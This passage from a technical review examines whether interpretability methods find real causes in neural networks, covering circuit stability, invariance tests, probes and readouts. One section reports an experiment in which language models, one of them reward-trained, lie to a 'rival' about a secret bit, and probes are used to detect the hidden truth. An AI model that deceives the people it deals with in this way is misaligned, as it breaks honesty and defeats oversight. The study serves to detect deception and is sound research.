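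At first, the models seemed to use different circuits for rare and common words. In all five models, circuits for words in the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits for words in different bands, though the differences were small. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger.

To check what the extra edges did, the researchers took the edges that appeared in all five conditions for each model, added the edges found only for one band, and measured how much the accuracy rose on that band and on the others. The edges added for rare words helped almost as much with every other band, whereas edges specific to rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. The last column of the table gives the average gain on other bands as a percentage of the gain on the edges' own band.

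| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Only 1 or 2% of the edges specific to one band appeared in all three repetitions of the search. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions were alone enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The researchers also tried interchange interventions, swapping the activations at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the same four models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

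A negative result like this could mean that the tests are too weak to find real differences, so Makou and colleagues built a case with a known difference. They trained ten small transformers on a task where the first symbol of the prompt decides which of two rules applies. Under one rule the model copies its answer from the prompt, and under the other it recalls the answer from a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads impaired the copying and left the recall intact, while disabling MLPs did the reverse, so these six models used different components for the two rules.

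The search and the tests found the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the word frequency result much more convincing, although a pretrained model may contain competing mechanisms that are harder to separate than these.

A smaller study of subject–verb agreement had similar results, with 94 to 99% of the gain from band-specific edges carrying over to the other bands. However, both tasks are simple, and all the pretrained models come from one family. The search also made a single decision about each edge for all positions in the prompt, so it could miss cases where two bands use the same edge at different positions.

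Makou and colleagues warn that a common way of evaluating circuits hides such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search had removed. The edges common to all five conditions scored between 0.22 and 0.85 higher in accuracy when evaluated this way than when evaluated alone. The extra connections can make even an incomplete circuit seem to reproduce the model.

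*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, found that different circuits for the same task can behave differently. It varied the choices an analyst makes, using only options from published implementations. The resulting circuits were more alike than random circuits of the same size, but agreement in how they behaved was barely above chance. The study covered only one model and one task, and the disagreement was greatest for the smallest circuits, some of which may have been too small to do the task properly. Still, two circuits from the same model and task may not be equivalent, so an analyst has to check by running each circuit on the other's inputs and comparing the results.

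### Keeping only the stable parts

One response to unstable circuits is to keep only the parts that reappear. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a mathematical guarantee. They run an existing search on 1,000 random subsets of the data. In their standard setting for images, each example has a 60% chance of being left out of a subset. A component goes into the circuit if the search selects it in more than 95% of cases, and stays out if the search rejects it in more than 95%. Otherwise, the method makes no decision about the component and leaves it out.

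A theorem then guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that no decision about an individual component would change after up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If p is the chance of leaving out an example and τ is the required level of agreement, then r is log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives about 1.17 before rounding, so the guarantee covers one edit. Larger datasets allow a higher p, which raises r, and the researchers report guarantees for up to 59 edits.

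The certified circuits were smaller than those from the ordinary search. For three language tasks in GPT-2 small, they had 38 to 75% fewer edges and were still correct on every test prompt. For an image classifier, they had about half as many components, and average accuracy rose from 83 to 95%. On a set of difficult photographs, it rose from 60 to 94%.

In the image results, the full network was right on only 78% of the ordinary images and 7% of the difficult ones, so a circuit that is right on 94% of the difficult images is not reproducing the network's behaviour. The measure also tests each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. High accuracy here means that a circuit is good at recognising its class, which is different from explaining what the network does.

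Filtering for stability may remove real causes. In the circuit for digital watches, the components that the method left out responded mostly to things like hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. Anani and colleagues regard these as spurious cues, and they are for someone who wants a clean watch detector. But if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, a complete explanation has to include that. Anani and colleagues also warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model, since the circuits may capture only part of the computation.

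Circuits can also be stable because they are too coarse. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components were largely the same across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks, because they consisted mostly of the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied a lot between examples.

### What to infer from an unstable circuit

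A small change to the example network shows how a fixed mechanism can produce an unstable circuit. Suppose the network now uses B as well as A, and computes Y = 2 × max(A, B) + D. Both A and B are copies of U, so either is enough. If a search tries to remove A first, the output stays the same, so the search drops A and must then keep B. If it starts with B, it keeps A. Any small difference in the data that changes the order will therefore change the circuit, even though the network is the same and both A and B are direct causes of Y.

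Makou and colleagues think that something similar happened in their experiments. They distinguish between noise in the search, several small circuits that are each sufficient, and several independent pathways in the model. Their results directly support the first two and are compatible with the third. Méloux and colleagues say their circuits might vary because the evidence fits several explanations equally well, which would remain a problem with unlimited data, or because the samples were small and the approximations poor. There are proofs for small networks that several circuits can fit equally well, but we cannot tell from instability alone which problem we have.

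If another sample of the same prompts would have given a different set of edges, the circuit is unstable, and the researcher has no good reason to claim that a single search has found the mechanism the model uses. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets is 0.8 or higher, and many of the circuits they found would not meet that standard.

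Instability is much weaker evidence that the edges in a circuit have no effect, or that the model uses different mechanisms for different inputs. To show that the edges have no effect, a researcher would have to intervene on them. To show that the mechanisms differ, the circuits found for two kinds of input should differ more than circuits from repeated searches on one kind, and each should work clearly worse on the other's inputs. The circuits for copying and recall met both conditions. The circuits for rare and common words differed slightly more than those from repeated searches, but they worked almost equally well on each other's prompts.

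## Why many non-causal explanations are invariant too

An explanation that names all the direct causes should be invariant, but an invariant explanation need not name the direct causes, or any causes. Bühlmann traces the inference from causes to invariance to Haavelmo. The reverse inference, from invariance to causes, received attention only recently, perhaps because statisticians now have datasets large and varied enough to detect invariance.

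Many sets of quantities usually pass the invariance test in any given collection of environments. If the premises hold, the set of direct causes is one of them, but the test doesn't show which one, so we can't conclude that a set is causal just because it passes.

### Environments that are all alike

Suppose a researcher splits a collection of prompts at random into two halves and treats each half as an environment. Apart from chance differences, everything has the same distribution in both halves, so P_e(Y | X_S) is the same for any set of quantities X_S, and every candidate explanation passes the invariance test. Even the empty set passes, because the test then requires only that the output have the same distribution in every environment.

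Environments are useful only if they differ. A researcher with a single data set can create different environments by splitting it on something the output cannot affect, such as the language of the prompt. Peters and colleagues show that adding an environment can rule out sets that passed before but can never make a failing set pass. The number ruled out depends on what changes between the environments.

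### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned this into a method called invariant causal prediction. It starts from a list of candidate quantities and has four steps:

1. Form every subset of the list, from the empty set to the whole list.
2. Test each subset for invariance at a significance level α, such as 0.05. This is the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a subset that really is invariant.
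3. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
4. Report the quantities that belong to all the subsets kept, which is their intersection.

The last step is needed because we don't know which of the remaining sets is the set of direct causes. A quantity that is in all of them must be a direct cause, whichever set is the right one.

Let S* be the set of direct causes and Ŝ the set that the method reports. The guarantee is

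P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

In other words, the chance that the method reports anything other than direct causes is at most α. This holds because S* is one of the subsets tested in step 2 and is invariant, so the test keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever the test keeps S*, the intersection cannot contain anything outside S*, whichever other subsets it keeps.

Researchers who run many tests normally have to make each one stricter, because the chances of error add up. Li and Goeman (2026) show in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* that this method needs no such correction, because it can make a false claim only if it wrongly rejects S*, the true set of causal predictors.

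The method may still report few causes or none, and a quantity it leaves out may well be a cause. Bühlmann stresses that the guarantee does not cover power, the chance of finding the causes that exist. He describes an application to data on 6,170 yeast genes in which the method found only eight cause-and-effect pairs, six of which matched strong effects in the gene-knockout experiments. According to Li and Goeman, short or empty results are particularly likely when causes are highly correlated with non-causes, which is common inside a neural network.

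The guarantee also requires a test whose actual error rate is no higher than its stated one. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, simulated systems with known causes and tried several tests designed to reject the true set 5% of the time. One natural design rejected it in 49% of the runs on a linear system, and another rejected it every time. Large differences between environments make invariance more informative but also harder to test, because a test can reject the true set when the causes have changed but the outcome still depends on them in the same way. If the test wrongly rejects S*, the intersection may include non-causes.

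### The method applied to the example network

In the example network, A and B are copies of the input U, D is a copy of V, the output is Y = 2A + D, and R is a copy of Y. The direct causes of Y are A and D. The candidates are A, B, D and R, so there are 16 subsets to test. We assume there are enough runs for every test result to be correct.

Between environments 1 and 2, only the frequency of U = 1 changes. The empty set fails because the distribution of Y changes. {D} also fails, because for a given D the output depends on A, which is 1 more often in environment 2. The other 14 subsets pass, including three that contain only one quantity:

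- {A} passes because D is equally common in both environments.
- {B} passes because B always equals A.
- {R} passes because R always equals Y.

These three sets have nothing in common, so the method reports the empty set.

Once we add environment 3, where D is 1 more often, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all fail. The smallest sets that still pass are {A, D}, {B, D} and {R}. Every larger set that includes one of them also passes, so 11 sets pass in all. Their intersection is still empty.

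We can learn more from the list of passing sets than from their intersection. Li and Goeman describe an earlier idea, the defining set, which is the smallest set certain to contain at least one cause. In the example it is {D, R}. Every passing set contains D or R, and the set of direct causes is one of the passing sets, so at least one of D and R must be a cause.

Li and Goeman extend this to count how many causes a set must contain. In one of their simulations, eight of ten variables were causes, but invariant causal prediction identified only one of them. From the same tests, they could conclude with 80% confidence that one set of four variables contained at least three causes.

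All of this assumes that the direct causes are on the list. If a researcher records only B and D, then {B, D} is the only set that passes in environments 1 to 3, so the method selects B as a direct cause, although the network never uses B. For cases with hidden common causes, Bühlmann gives a weaker guarantee that the selected quantities are at least indirect causes. This guarantee requires faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the causal structure makes them so. The example network violates faithfulness because holding B fixed also fixes A. An interpretability researcher who tests a few chosen directions in activation space can easily leave out a direct cause in the same way.

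### The limit of changing only the inputs

More environments of the same kind would not distinguish the causes from the non-causes. A and B are equal on every input, so {A, D} and {B, D} always pass or fail together. R equals Y on every input, so {R} always passes.

In a network without noise, a set of quantities X_S passes for every choice of input distributions if and only if its values determine the output Y, meaning that no two inputs give the same X_S but different outputs. If X_S determines Y, each value of X_S goes with the same output in every environment, so the set passes. If it doesn't, there are two inputs with the same X_S but different outputs. We can run the network only on one of them in the first environment and only on the other in the second. The same value of X_S then goes with different outputs, so the set fails.

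Varying the inputs can therefore show at most that the named quantities contain enough information to determine the output, not that the network uses them. This agrees with Cartwright's negative result about varying values, though it applies to sets of quantities instead of equations. In the example, 11 of the 16 subsets determine Y, and the same 11 pass in environments 1 to 3, so no further change of inputs could rule out any more subsets.

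Real networks may contain near copies more often than exact ones. If B differed from A on one input in ten thousand, {B, D} would fail in principle, but a researcher might need a great many runs to notice. Patel handles this by assuming a margin, a minimum amount by which every non-invariant set departs from invariance. Without a margin, at any given sample size, some departures are too small to distinguish from noise.

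Non-causal relations can be stable for other reasons too. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) lists symmetries, regularities such as repeating patterns, and artefacts of data collection. For example, if every environment uses the same labelling convention, a feature that reflects the convention can predict the labels in all of them.

### Randomising quantities inside the network

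The premises of the invariance test allow an environment to act on anything except the output and the rule that produces it. We can therefore add environments in which software overwrites internal quantities, as long as Y is still computed as 2A + D.

In environment 5, the inputs have the same distribution as in environment 1, but a fair coin flip replaces A before the network computes Y. In environment 6, A is normal again, and a random whole number from 0 to 3 replaces R. The table shows results for the 11 sets that passed in environments 1 to 3.

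| Sets | Environments 1–3 | With 5 added | With 5 and 6 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, D}, {A, B, D} | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| {B, D} | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| {R}, {A, R}, {B, R}, {D, R}, {A, B, R} | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| {B, D, R} | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| {A, D, R}, {A, B, D, R} | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Environment 5 separates A from B. When B = 1 and D = 0, the output used to be 2 on every run, but now it is 0 on half of them, so {B, D} fails. R is still an exact copy of Y, so {R} passes. Since {A, D} and {R} share no variables, the method still reports the empty set.

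Environment 6 separates R from the output. When R = 3, Y is now equally likely to be any of its four values, whereas before it was always 3. The set {A, R} isn't invariant either. When A = 0 and R = 0, the output used to be 0 on every run, but now it is 1 on half of them. Similar checks rule out {B, R}, {D, R} and {A, B, R}.

The set {B, D, R} is harder to rule out. Both Y = R and Y = 2B + D hold in environments 1 to 3. Only the first equation holds in environment 5, and only the second holds in environment 6. The set would therefore pass if we added either environment alone, and it fails only when we compare the two with each other. For instance, the values B = 0, D = 0 and R = 2 occur in both, but Y = 2 in environment 5 and Y = 0 in environment 6. The test compares only combinations of values that occur in both environments, so a set can also pass because the combinations that would make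 it fail don't occur in both.

Four sets are left, and their intersection is {A, D}, the correct answer. The earlier environments are still necessary. Without environment 3, D is equally common everywhere and the method returns only {A}. Without environment 2, A is equally common everywhere and the method returns only {D}. Both answers are incomplete, but neither includes a non-cause.

### Conditions for recovering all the direct causes

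Peters and colleagues prove that their method finds every direct cause, given enough data, in linear systems with normally distributed noise and suitable interventions. Any one of these designs is sufficient:

- For each variable other than the outcome, some environment sets that variable alone to a fixed value different from its usual average.
- For each variable other than the outcome, some environment rescales or shifts the noise in that variable alone.
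- There are two environments, and the second changes the noise in all the variables except the outcome at once, by independent random amounts.

They show with a counterexample why the fixed value has to differ from the average. Let W = −X + ε_W and Y = X + W + ε_Y, where X and ε_W have the same distribution with mean zero. The two effects of X on Y cancel, so Y = ε_W + ε_Y. Setting X to 0 leaves Y unchanged, and setting W to 0 gives Y = X + ε_Y, which has the same distribution. Y has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set passes and the method reports no causes, even though the experimenter intervened on both. Setting W to any other value would have shifted the average of Y.

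Much less intervention can be enough to identify all the direct causes. Suppose one direct cause is influenced by all the others and influences none of them. Peters and colleagues show that a single environment with an intervention on this cause is then enough, unless the coefficients happen to balance exactly. Bühlmann considers the known cases far from a full account of when the direct causes can be recovered.

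Patel gives a more general answer, which does not assume linear relations but requires two conditions. Under parent activation, every set that leaves out a direct cause fails the invariance test in some pair of environments. Under descendant activation, the same is true of every set that contains an effect of the outcome. If both conditions hold, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no effects of the outcome, and the smallest of them is the set of direct causes.

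When only the inputs to the example network vary, neither condition holds. {B, D} passes although it leaves out A, and {R} passes although R is an effect of the output. A researcher who chose the smallest passing set would choose {R} and explain the output by a copy of itself. Environments 5 and 6 prevent this by making {A, D} the smallest passing set. They do not quite satisfy descendant activation, because {A, D, R} still passes. The network has no noise, so A and D already determine Y, and R adds no information.

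Larger sets pass even under ideal conditions. In Patel's simulations with eight variables, sets containing the direct causes plus one variable that the outcome did not affect passed 92 to 100% of the time. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) also expect this in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, and choose among the passing sets with a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra variables.

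*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) lists similar conditions, including that non-causal predictors must not compensate exactly for a missing cause. B violates this condition because it compensates exactly for A.

Nobody can fully check such conditions from the data. Patel gives the example of a mechanism that saturates, where a large change in one cause pushes the outcome to its limit and changes in the other causes stop having an effect. In a simulation that gradually removed parent activation, the average overlap between the reported and the true causes fell from 0.41 to 0.15 and then to 0.03. The method more and more often reported almost nothing, which is at least better than reporting the wrong variables.

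*On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) proves that two extra environments can be enough to identify the entire causal graph, however many variables there are and even if the relations are nonlinear. Each variable has its own source of normally distributed noise, and the environments rescale every source by different amounts. Only one graph then fits the way the data change between environments. The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the noise sources and the variables determine each other. The result doesn't apply to the example network, because two input bits drive all the internal quantities and the output, and A and B have the same source. It also doesn't apply to any noise-free network in which one activation copies another.

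Even when the conditions hold, the search can take too long to finish. A set of 20 quantities has about a million subsets, and a set of 100 has more than 10^30. Peters and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest subsets, because a researcher can stop as soon as two passing subsets have nothing in common. They also suggest limiting the size of the subsets or first discarding quantities that do not help to predict the outcome. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) cites a proof that finding exactly invariant solutions is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case.

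### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables, but a photograph provides only pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, tried to learn the variables and the invariant relation together. In their motivating example, a classifier must tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures, so the classifier can learn to recognise grass and then fail on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cow photographs from one country show grass and 90% of those from another do, the link between cows and grass varies, and a method that looks for stable relations should discard it.

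The method looks for a representation (a set of features computed from the input) for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. In practice, it adds to the usual training objective a penalty that grows as the classifier gets further from optimal in any environment.

A small system from the same work shows how this can detect an effect of the outcome. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance σ², which is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, while the noise in X₂ has variance 1 in both. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in both environments, but for predicting Y from X₂ it is σ²/(σ² + ½), which is about 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. The coefficient of X₂ varies only because X₂ has its own noise. If X₂ were an exact copy of Y, as R is in the example network, its coefficient would be 1 in every environment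 and it would pass.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance in enough training environments extends to all environments when the relations are linear. They could not prove this for nonlinear relations.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) then showed that the method can fail badly. Its model has stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and unstable features, whose relation differs between environments. In the linear case, the method is guaranteed to find the stable features only if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, some combination of unstable features typically looks stable and lowers the error, so the method favors a solution that uses it.

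Two unstable features can have a stable sum. In one environment, feature 1 averages 2 for positive labels and −2 for negative ones, while feature 2 averages 0 for both. In a second environment, the features swap roles. Each feature has noise of variance 1. Their sum averages 2 for positive labels and −2 for negative ones in both environments, with the same variance, so it passes the invariance test. In a new environment where the signs of these averages are reversed, a classifier that relies on the sum will usually be wrong.

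A direction in activation space is a weighted sum of this kind. So a researcher who searches thousands of activations for a direction whose relation to the output is stable across a few environments may well find one that is stable only in those environments.

In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that uses only the stable features on almost all the training data and switches to the unstable ones on inputs unlike any in training. This classifier's penalty is tiny, so the method can hardly distinguish it from the intended solution. Its accuracy can be close to zero in new environments where the unstable features have the opposite relation to the label.

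They also point out that even when their method succeeds, the stable features it finds could just as well be effects of the label as causes of it, because the two cases give the same data.

### Hidden causal variables

Better environments would not remove every ambiguity. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, considered a very favourable case. The causes Z = (Z₁, …, Z_d) of an outcome Y are hidden, and researchers see only X = g(Z), where g is an unknown one-to-one function. The environments include interventions that set all the hidden causes at once to every possible combination of values. The aim is to recover the hidden causes, apart from their order and units of measurement.

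Let f be the true rule that gives the average of Y for each value of Z. Bing and colleagues first show that only one rule for predicting Y from X, f ∘ g⁻¹, has the smallest possible worst-case error across these environments. This rule recovers Z from X and then applies f.

They don't settle how to divide it into two steps. Let Ψ be any invertible function that maps the hidden variables to new ones. Then

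f ∘ g⁻¹ = (f ∘ Ψ⁻¹) ∘ (Ψ ∘ g⁻¹).

The function Ψ ∘ g⁻¹ recovers the new variables Ψ(Z) from X, and f ∘ Ψ⁻¹ predicts Y from them. Composing the two gives the original rule, f ∘ g⁻¹, so the predictions are equally good in every environment. Since Ψ can be any invertible function, we cannot identify the hidden causes from invariance alone.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already used the same identity, but only to simplify their training objective. It is harmless for predicting Y, because predictions depend only on the combined rule, but it is a serious problem when the aim is to explain how Y comes about.

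For example, let A and D now take any numerical value, with Y = 2A + D. Define P = 2A + D and Q = D³. We can calculate A and D from P and Q, so this is an invertible change of variables. In the new variables, Y = P. Y has two causes in the original description but only one, P, in the new description, where Q is irrelevant. Both descriptions predict Y correctly for every setting of A and D.

Both rules are linear, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Bing and colleagues prove that requiring a linear rule leaves this kind of freedom whenever there are two or more hidden variables. Only the combination of variables that determines Y has to keep its form, and the remaining dimensions can be remapped almost arbitrarily.

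Hidden variables are less of a problem when they lie between observed ones. Borriero and colleagues show that if X influences Y only through a hidden variable H, and there are no hidden common causes, we can treat X as a direct cause and the relation remains invariant. In the example network, someone who never recorded A could correctly describe the output as Y = 2U + D. If X and Y have a hidden common cause, however, only a weaker invariance is certain to hold, that of the remainder after subtracting the effect of X.

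In a trained network, the activations are visible, but concepts such as toxicity are hidden variables in this sense. Bing and colleagues conclude that identifying such variables takes further assumptions or other kinds of evidence. Earlier work has, for example, restricted the form of g or relied on knowing which variable each intervention changed. Someone who overwrites a single activation knows which activation changed, but still has to show which concept, if any, changed with it.

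## Stable correlates and downstream readouts

Some explanations that pass an invariance test name quantities with no influence on the output at all. Such a quantity may be a stable correlate or a downstream readout, depending on how it connects to the output. If we draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, a correlate shares a cause with the output, as B does in the example network:

B ← U → A → Y

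A readout is an effect of the output, as R is:

A → Y → R

Overwriting B or R leaves Y unchanged, so neither causes Y. This doesn't show which of them is the correlate. A researcher can find out by overwriting A or Y and checking whether B and R change. The table shows the results for the run with U = 0 and V = 0.

| Overwritten quantity | A | B | Y | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
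| A set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y set to 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| R set to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

R changes whenever Y does, whatever made Y change. B ignores changes in A and Y because it depends only on U.

The order of computation can also rule out readouts. If activations at layer 5 predict a choice that the model makes at layer 20, they can't be a readout of that choice, though they may be a correlate. Chatbots complicate this because each word they produce becomes a new input, so an activation can be a readout of one word and a cause of the next.

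### Inputs that are equal in the data

Two quantities may be correlated only because of the inputs someone chose. Suppose a network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. A hidden quantity H copies X₁, and the output Y copies H, so X₂ has no effect on Y. If we use only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), X₂ always equals H, and we could wrongly conclude that X₂ determines H, which determines Y.

This explanation passes a formal test that compares it with the network on each permitted input, first without intervention and then with H set to a chosen value in both. The first four rows of the table give the results, leaving out settings that don't change H. The last two rows use inputs that the test excludes.

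| Input (X₁, X₂) | H set to | Y in the network | Y according to the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Not set | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | Not set | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | Not set | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | Not set | 0 | 1 |

Setting H can't reveal the mistake, because the explanation is right that H determines Y. It is wrong about what determines H, and the test never changes X₁ and X₂ separately.

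The explanation's predictions are all true when the inputs are equal, but it is based on the wrong input, so its prediction for (1,0) is wrong. This matters because we want to know how the network computes its answer, partly so that we can predict what it will do with new inputs.

Another suggestion is to add the condition "X₁ = X₂" to the explanation. Such conditions are worth allowing because many mechanisms that models learn work only on typical inputs, and an account of the typical case is still useful. This condition would prevent wrong predictions, but it would not make X₂ the source of the answer, even on (0,0) and (1,1).

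More generally, every causal explanation depends on assumptions about the inputs. Suppose an explanation passes on n inputs, numbered 1 to n. The network might also receive the number, ignore it up to n, and add 1 to its result for anything higher. The explanation would then pass on all n inputs and fail on the next one, so no finite test can replace assumptions about the network. This objection concerns untested inputs, whereas the explanation with X₂ misdescribes the network even on the inputs we tested, and either (1,0) or (0,1) would have revealed the error.

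The same confusion can arise with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some label from a model's activations. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave language models a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the expected answer are always equal in conversations with allies, so a truth probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one.

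Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed. One model, Gemma-2-9B, had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. On its conversations with rivals, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the truth was still readable from the model. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt stated the bit, it may have read a stored copy of the input.

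Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. In these models, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals, so the same ambiguity in the training labels can lead to probes that track different things. In several models where the ranking reversed, the ranking was still correct at earlier layers. We would expect this if the probes at later layers were reading out the model's upcoming answer, but Jayabahu did not test whether the models use the directions the probes found.

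### Quantities that share a source

Showing that B is only a correlate is harder than showing the same for X₂. X₁ and X₂ are both inputs, so a researcher can intervene on them and give them different values just by choosing a new input. No choice of inputs separates A from B, so the researcher has to overwrite one of them.

It may be hard to tell whether two quantities agree because of the data or because of the network. If a refusal seems to depend on toxicity, a researcher can write harmless prompts that mention the same demographic groups and check whether refusal still tracks toxicity. If it does on every prompt, the two quantities may share a source inside the model, or the researcher may not have thought of the right prompt.

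### When a readout passes

An exact copy of the output always passes, but a noisy copy passes only under certain conditions. Let Y be a decision that is either 0 or 1, and suppose that R matches it 90% of the time whichever way the decision goes. If π is the base rate, the proportion of runs with Y = 1, then

P(Y = 1 | R = 1) = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)).

| Base rate of Y = 1 | P(Y = 1 given R = 1) | P(Y = 1 given R = 0) |
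|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

In 1,000 runs with a base rate of 0.1, Y equals 1 in 100 runs, and R equals 1 in 90 of those 100. Y equals 0 in the other 900 runs, and R wrongly equals 1 in 90 of those. So when R equals 1, Y is equally likely to be 1 or 0, although R copies Y as accurately as before.

If the copying stays 90% accurate, the noisy readout fails the invariance test only when the base rate changes. A researcher who balances every test set so that half the prompts lead to each decision keeps the base rate at 0.5, so the readout passes. Small changes in the base rate have effects that are hard to detect. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the first probability from 0.90 to 0.93, and the researcher would need about 1,250 runs with R = 1 in each environment to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level.

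R copies Y correctly with probability 0.9 at every base rate of Y, because Y directly causes R. If Y instead copied some quantity X with 90% accuracy, P(Y | X) would stay constant and P(X | Y) would change with the base rate of X. A quantity is therefore more likely to be a readout if the output predicts it stably but it doesn't predict the output stably. This comparison can't identify a readout that copies the output exactly, because both directions are then stable.

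### Stable blankets

A noisy readout that fails the invariance test on its own can pass it together with the real causes, and including it can improve the predictions. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) study this possibility in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*. Their main aim is to predict an outcome in unobserved environments, and finding its causes is secondary. Their version of invariance requires only that the average outcome, given the named variables, be the same in every environment.

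Pfister and colleagues define a set called the stable blanket. To construct it, we discard every direct effect of the outcome that the environments act on directly, along with everything downstream of those effects. From the remaining variables, we take the smallest set that contains all their information about the outcome. This set consists of the outcome's direct causes, its remaining direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. They prove that the stable blanket is invariant and that no other invariant set gives a smaller average squared error.

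Consider a system with a cause X and a noisy readout R:

Y = X + ε_Y and R = Y + ε_R.

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the environments change only the distribution of X. The best prediction of Y from X alone is X, with an average squared error of 1. The best prediction from X and R together is (X + R)/2, with an error of 0.5. This formula is the same in every environment, so {X, R} is invariant, and it also predicts Y better than the real cause alone. Reading the weights as causal effects would suggest that X and R each have an effect of 1/2 on Y, when the true effects are 1 and 0.

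R alone is not invariant, because its best coefficient changes with the variance of X, as the noisy effect's coefficient does in the example from Arjovsky and colleagues.

The number of readouts that stay in the blanket depends on which variables the environments act on. All the direct effects stay if the environments act on nothing, but only the direct causes are left if they act on every variable except the outcome. In our system, an environment that added a constant c to R would change the best prediction to (X + R − c)/2, so R would drop out of the blanket.

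The theorem assumes noisy variables, so it doesn't strictly cover a network without noise. But new inputs never act on a readout directly, because the network still computes it from the decision in the same way. In a search for the best stable predictor, there is therefore no reason to drop the readout until someone overwrites it.

### Probes and the information a model uses

Probes are the main source of evidence on this problem in language models. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it picks out a direction in activation space. To test whether the model uses that direction, researchers can remove it from the activations or steer the model by pushing the activations along it during a run.

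Since at least 2021, researchers have distinguished finding information in a model from showing that the model uses it. That year, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the 2021 study found that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task.

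Marks and Tegmark later compared directions that distinguish true from false statements in LLaMA-2 models. One was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Adding it to the activations for false statements closed 85% of the gap between the model's ratings of true and false statements, and subtracting it from the activations for true statements closed 97%. *MURANO* (2026) repeated this experiment and got 88% and 98%. But directions found by different methods had different causal effects, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) cites this result to explain why probe directions often work badly for steering.

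This is partly because most directions hardly affect the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A model's sensitivity was concentrated in a median of about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the total, and these directions varied from prompt to prompt. An ordinary probe can also use the directions to which the output is insensitive. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the sensitive directions, the median steering effect rose by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%. The other directions had therefore added little to detection and had made the probes worse at identifying what affects the output.

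### How a better probe can be less causal

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how the usual way of fitting a probe can favor unused directions. They compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, the weight on each is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

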